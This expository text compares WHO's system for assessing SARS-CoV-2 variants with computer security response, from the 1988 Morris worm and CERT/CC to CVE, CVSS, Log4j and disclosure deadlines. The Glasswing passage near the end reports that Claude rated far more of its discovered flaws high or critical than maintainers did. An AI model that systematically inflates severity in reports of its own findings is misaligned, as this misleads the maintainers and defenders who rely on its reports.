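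Subissi and colleagues describe how the group assesses a variant. Genomes are usually the first data to arrive, through public databases such as GISAID. The experts compare them with the original 2019 virus, looking mainly at the spike protein, and check the mutations against a list of those with known or suspected effects. Mutations don't always predict how a variant will behave. The Theta variant had four of the most worrying ones but hardly spread. The group therefore also looks at how fast cases are growing, whether more patients need hospital care and whether people are catching the disease again. It reaches its conclusions by the Delphi method, in which experts typically give their opinions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own.

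### Three categories

WHO sorts notable variants into three categories. It tightened the definitions in 2023, so the table gives both versions. The earlier wording comes from WHO's *Tracking SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2021), as the page stood on 29 November 2021, and the later wording from WHO's *Updated working definitions and primary actions for SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2023).

| Category | November 2021 | Since 2023 |
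|---|---|---|
| Variant under monitoring | Genetic changes that may affect the virus's behaviour, and some indication of future risk, but unclear evidence of impact | Similar genetic changes, plus early signs of a growth advantage; or very many mutations in key places, with community spread in at least two countries within two to four weeks |
| Variant of interest | Genetic changes with a known or predicted effect, and either significant spread in multiple countries or another apparent impact that suggests a global risk | Similar genetic changes, and either a growth advantage in more than one WHO region or another apparent impact that suggests a global risk |
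| Variant of concern | Meets the definition above, and is linked to easier transmission or a harmful change in the epidemic; or to greater virulence or different symptoms; or to weaker protection from public health measures, tests, vaccines or treatments | Meets the definition above, and with moderate or high confidence causes worse disease; or strains health systems enough to require major interventions; or significantly weakens vaccines' protection against severe disease |

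Agreed definitions let a panel discuss only whether a new variant qualifies as dangerous. Without them, the panel also has to settle what counts as dangerous, and members who dislike the likely verdict on the variant can always reopen that question. The word "or" saves more time because meeting one criterion in the last row is enough, so a panel with good evidence about spread does not have to wait for hospital records.

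Each category also comes with a list of actions. For a variant of concern, countries should share complete genomes, report their first cases to WHO and, where they can, study the variant in patients and laboratories. WHO does not have to negotiate these requests again for each new variant.

The 2021 definitions contained hardly any numbers, though. They did not specify how large an increase in transmissibility had to be or how many countries counted as "multiple". WHO could also designate a variant that did not meet all the criteria, after consulting the group. The definitions therefore reduced the scope for disagreement but still left much to judgement.

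### 26 November 2021

The group met on a Friday, two days after South Africa's notification. The evidence in WHO's statement came to five points:

- The variant had a large number of mutations, some of them worrying.
- Infections in South Africa had risen steeply in recent weeks, just as laboratories began to detect it.
- Its cases seemed to be increasing in almost all provinces.
- Preliminary evidence suggested that it reinfected people more often than other variants of concern.
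- PCR tests still detected it, and one widely used test could pick it out by the missing S-gene signal.

Judging by the missing signal, the variant was turning up faster than in earlier surges. In its statement, WHO concluded from this only that the variant might have a growth advantage.

The group decided that the evidence indicated a harmful change in the epidemic, one of the alternative criteria for a variant of concern, and advised WHO to designate Omicron as one. WHO did so the same day. According to dates listed by Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, WHO had placed Omicron under monitoring on 24 November, so the variant skipped the middle category.

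WHO's *Update on Omicron* (2021), published on 28 November, reports that it was not yet clear whether Omicron spread more easily than Delta or made people sicker. Something else might have caused the rise in cases. More South Africans were going into hospital, but this might have reflected the larger number of infections. Many of the first patients were university students, and younger people tend to have milder disease. WHO expected the answer on severity to take "days to several weeks". Studies of vaccines, rapid antigen tests and some treatments were also under way.

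WHO raised the alarm about a variant's spread on Friday and on Sunday did not know whether it spread more easily. It could do so because the definition's phrase "detrimental change in COVID-19 epidemiology" describes what is happening in the population, whatever the cause. Cases can rise because a virus passes more easily between people, because it evades their immunity or because of a few large student parties. The group judged the pattern worrying enough without knowing which explanation was right.

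### A fast label and slower knowledge

The label came two days after notification, but it meant only that governments should treat the variant as a priority. Learning how Omicron behaved took much longer. In spring 2022, Subissi and colleagues reported that it had displaced Delta largely by escaping immunity, as well as by spreading more easily, and that it was less virulent.

They also explain why some answers came faster than others. Laboratories can test immune escape by mixing live virus with antibodies from people's blood, and different laboratories get similar results. Laboratory methods for assessing infectivity and virulence had many gaps, so scientists had to wait for data from patients. Hospitals rarely linked patients' records to the genome of the infecting virus, and patients were hard to compare because they differed in age, immunity and quality of care.

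Limited access to live virus also slowed the work. Anyone can download a genome within minutes, but testing a live virus requires a sample, permission to ship it and a secure laboratory. There was no central collection of variants, and international shipping was difficult. WHO had recently opened the BioHub, a facility through which countries can voluntarily share samples. GISRS had been moving viruses between laboratories for decades, but coronavirus researchers were still building an equivalent when Omicron appeared.

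Even some official reassurance went beyond the evidence. On 29 November, WHO's European office said that, based on available evidence, current vaccines reduced severe disease and death "against all COVID-19 variants". WHO had named Omicron three days earlier and was still studying how well vaccines worked against it.

### Did the group decide too soon?

There is a reasonable case that it did. Cases in South Africa had started very low, so even a modest outbreak would look steep. The evidence of reinfection was preliminary, and nobody knew how severe the illness would be. A frightening label can also do damage that a later correction cannot undo, such as ruining a tourist season. The label was not the only cause of the travel bans, though, since Britain imposed its restrictions on the same day.

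The main reason to act early was how fast Omicron was growing. If WHO had waited three weeks for better evidence on severity, Omicron would have grown about 150-fold relative to Delta, at the rate Viana and colleagues later estimated. Most of what WHO asked countries to do, such as sequencing and reporting, was worth doing even if the variant turned out to be mild. The decision therefore seems right given what the group knew, provided that WHO was willing to downgrade the variant later.

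WHO did lower its labels, at least in the middle category. By late March 2022 it had moved one variant of interest, Delta, up to the top category and lowered the other eight. Iota kept its status for about six months and Lambda for almost nine. The original labels were not necessarily mistakes, because WHO also lowers a variant's label when another variant displaces it.

The top category is harder to judge. Alpha, Beta, Gamma, Delta and Omicron all spread widely enough to justify attention, so WHO has never had to withdraw that label as a false alarm. Omicron kept it for almost 16 months, until March 2023, although scientists had known for much of that time that it was less virulent than Delta. By then the label was much less useful, because Omicron's descendants had made up more than 98 per cent of public sequences since February 2022 and WHO counted them all as the same variant of concern.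 In October 2022 the group considered two fast-growing descendants and, in WHO's *TAG-VE statement on Omicron sublineages BQ.1 and XBB* (2022), declined to label them separately.

WHO changed its system for classifying variants on 15 March 2023. It began to classify Omicron's descendants separately, moved the original Omicron to a list of previously circulating variants and reserved Greek letters for variants of concern. It also narrowed that category to variants that are major steps in the virus's evolution and require major public health interventions, as WHO (2023) explained in a statement the next day.

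Omicron would probably not have met the new definition on the evidence of 26 November 2021. The group would have needed moderate or high confidence that the variant caused worse disease, would strain health systems, or weakened vaccines' protection against severe disease. Two days later, WHO said it did not yet know how severe Omicron was or how it affected vaccines' protection. Omicron might therefore have spent several weeks in a lower category. The change makes false alarms less likely, but it would also delay the highest warning for a variant that spreads fast before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

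WHO still uses the lower categories. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that WHO raised BA.2.86 to a variant of interest in November 2023, although it saw no change in severity. In September 2025, WHO listed one variant of interest and five variants under monitoring.

### The group and its laboratories in 2025 and 2026

TAG-VE has survived the end of the COVID-19 emergency and now covers other viruses, including those that cause MERS, mpox and dengue. It still assesses coronavirus variants. Medical Brief dates its first evaluation of one called BA.3.2 to December 2025, and WHO rated the overall risk as low, according to Open Magazine's *What Is the New Covid Variant BA.3.2 and Should You Be Worried?*

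WHO also has a permanent network of coronavirus laboratories. In January 2020 it created a group of reference laboratories to confirm test results for countries that could not do so themselves. It later turned this group into the WHO Coronavirus Network (CoViNet), which also covers animal health, wastewater and new coronaviruses. WHO uses the network's data to support TAG-VE. CoViNet had 36 laboratories in 21 countries when it first met in March 2024, according to CIDRAP's *Coronavirus Vaccines R&D Roadmap*. By 2026 it had 58 in 35 countries, according to the University of Oxford, whose research unit in Vietnam joined that March.

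The growth in laboratories has not produced more data. In its *COVID-19 Global Risk Assessment* covering the end of 2025, WHO warned that countries were sequencing less, sharing fewer sequences and reporting less, which weakened its assessment. Its separate advisory group on COVID-19 vaccines found "persistent and increasing gaps" in reports of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, according to WHO's December 2025 *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines*. Less sequencing can make a variant much easier to miss. If a variant causes 3 per cent of infections, a random sample of 100 genomes has a 95 per cent chance of including it, while a sample of 25 has a 53 per cent chance.

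The five variants that WHO was monitoring in September 2025 had reached its list 90 to 207 days after their earliest known samples, with a median of 121 days. Omicron took 15 days, counting from the 9 November specimen that WHO treated as the first. This comparison exaggerates any decline in WHO's speed, because Omicron grew unusually fast and had unusually many mutations, and a slower variant's growth takes longer to become visible. It does suggest that Omicron is a poor guide to how quickly WHO lists an ordinary variant.

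WHO also has much less money. The United States completed its withdrawal on 22 January 2026. By then it had stopped its funding and recalled all its personnel, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's statement *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). It had been paying more than $680 million a year, as CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains* reports. WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 per cent, to $4.2 billion, and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34, according to 林's *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (2026). A quarter of the 9,401 people on its staff in early 2025 left within six months.

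China now pays more in compulsory WHO membership fees than any other member, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 it promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 林 reports that there was no record of any payment 17 months later. Even if paid in full, the pledge would replace only about a seventh of the American money each year.

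The laboratories are less exposed to these cuts than WHO's headquarters. In *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026), WHO notes that its influenza collaborating centres use their official status to secure funding at home. It was also adding centres in Senegal, South Africa and Hong Kong. The cuts are more likely to affect the staff who call meetings, combine data and help countries ship samples. WHO still funds some surveillance directly. In April 2026, *International Pathogen Surveillance Network launches second round of catalytic grant funding* (2026) announced $1.8 million in grants for poorer countries.

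American scientists still take some part in the networks. In April 2026 WHO still listed the United States among the hosts of its influenza collaborating centres, and its list of coronavirus laboratories includes the CDC. CDC staff also joined the influenza vaccine meeting in February 2026 by video. Their participation was uncertain until the administration confirmed it that month, and the US health department limited it to technical expertise, surveillance data and scientific discussion, according to Michigan Public's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026).

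Michigan Public (2025) reported that fewer influenza samples were already reaching the collaborating centres in late 2025, though WHO would not give figures. Arnold Monto, an epidemiologist at the University of Michigan, said this left less data for choosing vaccine strains. Demetre Daskalakis, a former senior CDC official, worried that the slowdown at the CDC could be harder to reverse, because other countries may now hesitate to share data with the United States.

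## Computer emergency response teams since the 1988 worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a self-copying program began spreading across the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 machines used mostly by researchers. Nobody had the job of receiving reports of such an attack, but programmers at two universities had taken the program apart within 36 to 40 hours of its release. Telling everyone else what they had found was much harder, and the US government set up the first emergency response team largely to fix this problem.

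### The Morris worm

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the worm, apparently intending a harmless experiment. A worm is a program that spreads without help from users. This one got in by guessing passwords and by exploiting flaws in two standard programs, sendmail, which delivers mail, and fingerd, which answers queries about users. It attacked only two makes of computer, running operating systems based on the University of California, Berkeley's version of Unix. It did not damage files, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until they could do little besides run copies of it.

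In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) reconstructed the response from emails and public postings. He took part in the response while at Purdue University. The table gives his times as hours after the worm's release, which he puts at about 5 p.m. Eastern time.

| Hours | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | Berkeley staff notice an unusual load on a machine |
| 13 | Berkeley sends out a first fix, for sendmail only |
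| 22 | Spafford warns that the sendmail fix is not enough |
| 28 | Purdue publishes a simple way to block infection |
| 36 | MIT finishes decompiling the worm |
| 40 | Berkeley finishes decompiling it |

Decompiling means turning a program's machine code back into readable source code. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) describe in *With Microscope and Tweezers* how their group at MIT decompiled the worm. They obtained copies early on Thursday afternoon, and two students decoded its hidden text that evening. The main work began after midnight, when about eight people divided up the routines, and it took about five hours. It showed that the worm did not destroy data or leave behind anything that would do so later. Many administrators had feared that it did. Most of the 36 hours were spent noticing the worm, getting a copy and deciding that it needed a full analysis.

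Several groups independently worked out the worm's fingerd attack. Edward Wang at Berkeley did so at about 8 a.m. on Thursday and emailed his colleagues, who did not read the message for more than 12 hours. Two programmers at Purdue made the same discovery at 6 p.m., but a mail fault kept their explanation from leaving the university. An MIT programmer worked it out an hour later and telephoned Berkeley. The University of Rochester sent out a description at about 7.30 p.m., more than 11 hours after Wang's discovery.

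### Cutting off the experts' email

Many sites shut down their mail, which was one of the worm's routes in, or left the network altogether. Eichin and Rochlis call the shutdowns a serious mistake, because experts were using email to send warnings and fixes. Closed mail relays delayed some critical messages by up to 20 hours, and the worm could still spread inside a disconnected site by its other routes. The Defense Communications Agency also cut the mail links between the military and research networks from 11.30 on Thursday morning until 11 on Friday.

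One of the delayed messages was an anonymous warning from Andy Sudduth at Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned. Sudduth posted it at 3.34 a.m. on Thursday, more than four hours before Wang worked out the fingerd attack. It listed three steps to stop the worm, including one that closed the fingerd hole. Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* says the warning took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. The time stamps reproduced in *With Microscope and Tweezers* suggest it took about 50. By either figure, MIT had finished decompiling the worm before the warning arrived.

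MIT and Berkeley never disconnected from the network, so they could trade code. But when MIT telephoned Berkeley at 5.45 on Friday morning, the person who answered needed some convincing that the caller was not the attacker.

GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the episode in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). It accepted that disconnecting from the network worked in the short run but found that this delayed news of the fixes. Users also did not know whom to tell about the worm. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert on site and received conflicting advice, so its staff struggled to decide which fix to trust.

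Nobody established how many computers the worm infected. The familiar figure of 6,000 came from a guess that the worm had reached 10 per cent of MIT's machines. Reporters then applied that percentage to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users for reports estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Within two days, programmers had found out what the worm could do, but no organisation was responsible for finding out whom it had affected.

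### What the volunteers already had

The Morris worm is good evidence that experts can sometimes characterize a threat within days without a standing response network, but much weaker evidence that preparation makes no difference. Berkeley's group maintained the software that the worm attacked and already had an online newsgroup for distributing fixes. According to Eichin and Rochlis, every site that made quick progress had the Unix source code, which most manufacturers kept secret. People also phoned colleagues they knew and trusted.

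Berkeley was also lucky. A Unix workshop had brought outside experts to town, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). The *Proceedings* also warns that for many systems, only the manufacturer has the necessary skills. A worm written for one of those systems might have defeated the volunteers, or at least taken them longer to stop.

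This worm was also easy to notice because it overloaded the machines it infected. Experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have stayed hidden for weeks while it altered files.

### The CERT Coordination Center

The National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency, brought more than 75 researchers and officials together on 8 November, six days after the worm's release. They agreed on 11 recommendations. The main one was a coordination centre that people could reach at any hour, to take reports and give out solutions. The others included:

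- a response team of specialists who had agreed in advance to help;
- telephone lines with recorded announcements, in case the network itself failed;
- a standard way to check that a fix was genuine;
- shared tools for analysing hostile programs.

Participants at the meeting also advised the government to keep up its relations with the "old boy network" of computer scientists, because this network, rather than government staff, had stopped the worm. Eichin and Rochlis, who attended, doubted that many of the suggestions would be effective. They had needed only a disassembler and a manual, and they noticed that no manufacturers had taken part.

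The defence research agency DARPA had sponsored the Internet's development. On 14 November, days after the worm, its deputy director for research met the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and they agreed to start a team there (Claims Journal, 2015). The centre began with only "a handshake agreement", according to *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020). The Defense Department announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 6 December, and the first emergency call came that night. DARPA (1988) presented CERT as a prototype for teams that would serve other groups of computer users.

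The team's hub, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), had little expertise of its own at first. By the end of the first week its manager, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work on it part-time. Some of the early staff had no background in security. They answered the phone, wrote down the details and passed them to someone who understood the system involved. By mid-1989 the centre had a core of five people and more than 100 outside specialists on call.

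DeHart (1989) announced that the centre's mission was to supplement the ways "informally organized experts" already handled emergencies. The centre gave those experts a permanent telephone number and everyone else a way to find them. It had no authority over anyone, so it had to earn enough credibility for people to follow its advice.

### How the teams learned to trust one another

Other agencies soon started their own teams, which created a new coordination problem. In October 1989 a worm called WANK (Worms Against Nuclear Killers) infected computers on DECnet, a different kind of network from the internet. Scientists at several sites analysed it separately, and small errors in their analyses hid that they were all studying the same worm. Better communication might have revealed this sooner. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) gives the incident as the reason it was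 founded in 1990. It began with 11 teams, nine of them from the US government, and took its present name in 1992.

A team that reports a break-in reveals its weaknesses, so members needed some assurance about who would see the information. FIRST required an existing member to nominate each newcomer and at least two thirds of its steering committee to approve the application. The applicant had to explain whom it served, whom to contact and how it kept communications secure. Slayton and Clarke found that knowing people personally still mattered. Barbara Fraser of CERT/CC vouched for the German research network's team after meeting one of its founders at two conferences in the summer of 1993. Members also held closed technical meetings and went out to dinner afterwards, and one organiser recalled that this slowly built trust.

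Sharing information became harder as FIRST grew. By September 1996 it had 59 members, 39 per cent of them commercial. Some members worried that companies would compete with one another or that confidentiality agreements with customers would stop them from sharing what they knew. FIRST had a list of contacts but no practice of reporting quickly, and when the Melissa virus spread around the world in March 1999, it took almost four days to collect reports from its members and produce a global summary.

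European teams tried a central service, EuroCERT, from 1997 to 1999. Some resented it as too top-down, and the teams could not agree on what it should do. In 2000 they replaced it with a lighter arrangement called Trusted Introducer, which lists teams it recognises as legitimate and, for a fee, checks whether a team follows good practice. By 2006 it listed 92 teams and had accredited 48. The organisers of a two-day European training course for new staff added a social evening because participants wanted more time to get to know one another.

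Slayton and Clarke conclude that accreditation and common standards helped people cooperate with strangers, but that much of the system stayed regional. People formed ties with those who lived nearby, spoke the same language and had the same funders. The history draws on documents and interviews with 17 early leaders. It is good evidence of how these people built trust, but it does not measure how much time trust saved in an emergency.

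### From a private report to a public advisory

Response teams also deal with flaws that nobody has attacked yet. Intruders can learn about such a flaw from its published fix. In October 1988, shortly before the worm, Berkeley sent out a fix for a flaw in a file-transfer program, but other makers of Unix had not prepared theirs. GAO reports that intruders then used the flaw to enter computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which was still waiting for a manufacturer's fix, and at Mitre Corporation, which had overlooked one machine when installing the fix.

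In coordinated disclosure, the people who know about a flaw keep it private for an agreed time so that those who can fix it can prepare. CERT/CC became an intermediary in this process, particularly for flaws that affect many manufacturers. One example is KRACK, a weakness in how Wi-Fi devices set up encryption, which the Belgian researcher Mathy Vanhoef found in 2017.

1. **Intake.** Vanhoef first wrote to the makers of products he had tested, in mid-July. Their replies showed him how widespread the problem was, and he turned to CERT/CC for help.
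2. **Validation.** The centre's analysts check that a reported flaw is real, that it is new and that it is serious enough to justify their time. They cannot coordinate every report.
3. **Finding the affected makers.** This is hard when many products share the same code or standard. KRACK came from the Wi-Fi standard itself, so almost every maker of Wi-Fi equipment had to check its products. CERT/CC sent out a broad notice on 28 August.
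4. **Private coordination.** The makers prepare and test fixes. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days even if some have not finished, which stops a slow company from delaying everyone indefinitely. It can publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw.
5. **Advisory.** The centre published its note on KRACK on 16 October, 49 days after the broad notice, with a list of makers and whether their products were affected.

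Telling more makers protects more users but makes a leak more likely. If each of 100 makers independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A maker can also reveal the secret by publishing its fix before the agreed date, as the operating system project OpenBSD did weeks early with KRACK.

The programmers who analysed the Morris worm had faced a similar choice. The MIT group explained publicly how the worm worked but held back the source code, because somebody could have added a destructive line or two and released the worm again. The National Computer Security Center also pressed Purdue to delete a disassembled copy, though any infected site could easily have produced its own.

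### CVE numbers and severity scores

Different teams need a shared name for a flaw so they can tell they are discussing the same one. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system has provided identifiers made up of a year and a number. The non-profit company MITRE runs the system for the US government, and hundreds of software makers and other organisations assign the identifiers. They can reserve one while a flaw is still private, so the manufacturers, the researcher and CERT/CC can use the same label before publication. KRACK received ten identifiers because it covered several related weaknesses.

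The identifier does not show how bad a flaw is. For that, many teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains and which runs from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 starts with how easily an attacker could use the flaw:

exploitability = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

Here *V* depends on how the attacker reaches the target, *C* on how complicated the attack is, *P* on what access the attacker already needs and *U* on whether a user must act. An attack over the network (0.85) that is simple (0.77) and needs neither an account (0.85) nor any user action (0.85) scores 3.9. If it also gives the attacker complete control of the target's data and operation, the formula normally adds 5.9, for a total of 9.8. If the same attack is complicated instead of simple, *C* falls to 0.44 and the total to 8.1.

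The inputs have fixed values, which makes the score more repeatable than WHO's 2021 variant categories, although analysts can still disagree about whether an attack is complicated. Scores of 9 or more count as critical, and the Log4j flaw of 2021 received the maximum of 10. The score measures how much harm a flaw could do, not whether attackers are using it, so the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a separate list of flaws that have already been exploited.

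### WannaCry and direct contact between experts

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment, spread to computers in some 150 countries and disrupted many English hospitals. The flaw the worm exploited originally scored 8.1 in the US National Vulnerability Database, below the critical range.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who had the week off work, got a copy from a fellow researcher that afternoon. He saw that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, so he registered it, which is a routine way to count infected machines. This stopped the worm, because copies that could reach the address shut down before encrypting anything. Hutchins did not know this when he registered the address, but another researcher's analysis and his own test then confirmed it.

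Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that the response to WannaCry showed the value of direct channels between technical experts, which can work outside national politics and normal diplomacy. Hutchins's experience fits this, since he got his sample of the worm from a friend within hours and needed no government's permission. It also resembles 1988, when people who already knew one another did much of the work. Luck also played a large part, because a worm without that web address would have kept spreading.

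Direct channels could do little to shorten the earlier delays. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. The US National Security Agency had reportedly known about the flaw for years before telling Microsoft, and response teams cannot act on a flaw that a government keeps secret.

### Reliance on American government money

According to GAO, CERT/CC expected in 1989 to depend on DARPA funding for perhaps three to five years, until Internet users recognised its value and other money became available. The US government was still its main supporter more than three decades later. The government also pays for the CVE system, which teams worldwide use.

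On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE system's board that its contract to run the system would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Some board members announced a foundation that would seek more varied funding, and the European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May. If the contract had lapsed, the existing records would have survived, and organisations with reserved numbers could have kept assigning them for a while. The main danger was that people would gradually start using different names for the same flaw. Several competing systems would depend less on one government's budget, but unless they kept their numbers aligned, they could bring back the confusion that the WANK worm caused.

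An earlier warning came in February 2024, when the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and other details to CVE records, slowed its work sharply and built up a large backlog. New flaws still received names, but many had to wait for the analysis that helps administrators decide what to fix first.

CISA lost about a third of its staff during 2025. It also stopped funding a long-standing centre through which state and local governments share information about attacks, and the centre began charging membership fees. These cuts are more likely to affect routine work, such as finding an obscure manufacturer or warning a small town's water utility, than the analysis of a famous worm, which attracts volunteers.

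The wider network has kept growing. In January 2026, SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) put FIRST's membership at more than 820 teams, with CISA still among them. Another SecurityBrief UK report gives a figure of over 837 teams in 115 countries. FIRST expects 2026 to be the first year with more than 50,000 published CVEs, or about 137 a day, and AI tools that find flaws in bulk could push the number higher.

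## Security teams at software makers, and projects without one

Response teams such as CERT/CC pass most flaws they hear about to the software's makers, who can usually find out more about a flaw than anyone else. Large software companies have a permanent product security incident response team (PSIRT) that receives reports of flaws, checks them and arranges the fixes. Many widely used programs have no such team because volunteers maintain them in their spare time.

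### What the maker knows

A maker's engineers can read the source code, find the faulty lines and see which other parts of the program depend on them. Outsiders who have only the finished program must decompile it first, as programmers did with the Morris worm. Lacking the source code still seems to hold attackers back, even with AI. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and reports flaws, thinks AI is better at working out a flaw from its published fix than at finding and exploiting one in closed-source software (quoted in Otto, 2026, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*).

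The maker also has the build history, which records the code in each version. If a faulty routine first appeared in the March release, the maker can tell customers within minutes that the February release is not affected.

Finally, the maker often knows who its customers are. In November 2026 a researcher revealed more than 30 serious flaws in N-central, a tool that IT departments use to run networks remotely. Its maker, N-able, took its hosted copies offline and told customers to turn off their own servers (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*). An outsider could have published a warning, but could not have shut down the hosted copies or written to every customer.

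### From report to release

A security team first acknowledges a report, so that the finder knows somebody is dealing with it. An engineer then reproduces the flaw, ideally with a proof of concept, a short program or set of instructions that triggers it. The team works out which versions contain the flaw and rates its severity. By then it knows enough to decide whether to rush out an emergency fix or wait for the next regular release. Developers write the fix and test it on every supported version, and the team publishes it with an advisory.

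Since 2003, Microsoft has released most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Customers can plan their testing around the date, and Microsoft's staff get regular practice, much as the influenza laboratories do from WHO's twice-yearly choice of vaccine strains. A finished fix may wait several weeks for release, so Microsoft sometimes releases an urgent one early.

### OpenSSL and Log4j

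OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had one full-time developer when a Google engineer reported the Heartbleed flaw on 1 April 2014. A few others helped part-time, and donations came to about $2,000 a year. Two Google engineers prepared the fix. Later that month the Linux Foundation got a dozen technology companies to pledge money for neglected projects, and that money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

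Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record their own activity. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an attacker could take over a computer by getting it to log a particular piece of text. The engineer emailed the security address of the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j, and the committee that manages the foundation's logging projects. According to press reports at the time, the Log4j team consisted of 16 unpaid volunteers.

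These volunteers characterized the flaw quickly. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the bug report they received included a description, a pointer to the faulty code and a proof of concept, and developers were reviewing a fix within five days. The project's public records showed that the faulty feature dated from July 2013. The board counted the foundation's clear roles for checking and approving code among the things that went right.

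The project had more trouble keeping the flaw secret than a company would have. The foundation judged secrecy impractical because so many people used Log4j, and the developers discussed the fix on a public website. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly hidden picture of a working attack. The board thought the company had probably learned of the flaw from a test version of the fix, released three days earlier, but could not confirm this. Apache rushed out the official fix on 10 December, 16 days after the first report. Researchers found four more flaws in Log4j before the end of the month, so administrators who had just finished updating had to start again.

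Outsiders improvised much of the help. Many defenders first heard about the flaw on Twitter. CISA set up group chats with companies on Slack, and members of a partnership it had recently formed with industry gave it 17 threat analyses days before publishing them.

### Nobody had a customer list

Apache could describe the flaw but had no way to find out whom it affected. Anyone could download Log4j without registering, and developers had built it into thousands of other programs. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. The board found that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j, but that few organisations knew this.

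This slows everyone down because each maker in a chain may have to wait for the one before it. In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs a scheduling program that contains another company's reporting tool, which in turn contains Log4j. If each company needs five days to install the fix, test it and tell its customers, the hospital gets the fix ten days after Apache releases it. A faster team at Apache would not shorten those ten days. With a software bill of materials, which lists the components in each product, the hospital could find Log4j on the first day and disconnect the program while it waited.

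The board's 19 recommendations included better tools for making such lists and a trial of paid maintenance for critical open-source software. The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. It was surprised to find less exploitation than many experts had predicted, although nobody had collected reliable figures.

The board also feared that researchers would be deterred from reporting flaws privately if China had punished Alibaba for telling Apache before telling the government, as press reports claimed. It could not confirm those reports. South African scientists similarly worried that travel bans would deter the reporting of new variants.

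### The end of the review board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021 to study major incidents, somewhat as investigators study plane crashes. The board brought together officials and company experts and relied on voluntary cooperation. It approached nearly 80 organisations and people for its first review, which covered Log4j. In a report on that review, the board asked for the legal powers and money to ensure that it was "built to last" (Cyber Safety Review Board, 2023).

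Less than two years later, in January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board was partway through reviewing Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

### When the maker plays a flaw down

The maker knows the most about a flaw but has reasons to understate it. A high severity rating alarms customers and takes engineers away from other work, while customers bear much of the risk of a delay. One of the board's later reviews, published in 2024, describes how Microsoft left an inaccurate explanation in place. In 2023, the company had published a likely explanation of how hackers got into its email service. It told the board that November that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until the following March, after the board had asked repeatedly.

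Finders can have the opposite bias, because a serious flaw brings them more credit. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) cites an analysis that compared ratings of flaws found by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The maintainers' ratings were probably more accurate. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that when security firms it hired checked 1,752 flaws that its model had rated high or critical, they agreed about 62 per cent of the time.

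A deadline for publication gives the maker a reason to fix a flaw quickly. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to allow 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would now publish 90 days after its report, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich argues that the extra 30 days no longer make sense because attackers with AI can work out a flaw almost as soon as its fix appears. In 2021 the Log4j fix was publicly visible for ten days, and the board found no confirmed malicious use in that time.

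Project Zero used to check whether a flaw was fixed before deciding when to publish, and often had to contact a company several times before the two agreed. It now reports too many flaws to keep doing this. It also ignores severity when it sets a deadline, arguing that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Anthropic does set deadlines by severity. From January 2027 it will allow 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will generally accept the maintainer's rating if the two disagree. A maker could therefore gain 15 days by understating a flaw's severity.

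An outside coordinator such as CERT/CC helps when the maker does not answer or when the two sides need a second opinion. Anthropic will aim to bring one in after 15 days of silence instead of 30.

Deadlines can get reluctant software makers to fix flaws, but they don't give a volunteer project more people. Companies also warned Project Zero that a very short deadline might make them fix the flaws it reported before worse ones, or stop trying to meet the deadline. Anthropic had let some serious flaws pass its own 90-day deadline without publishing them, and in November it gave those projects another 30 days.

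### More flaws than people to check them

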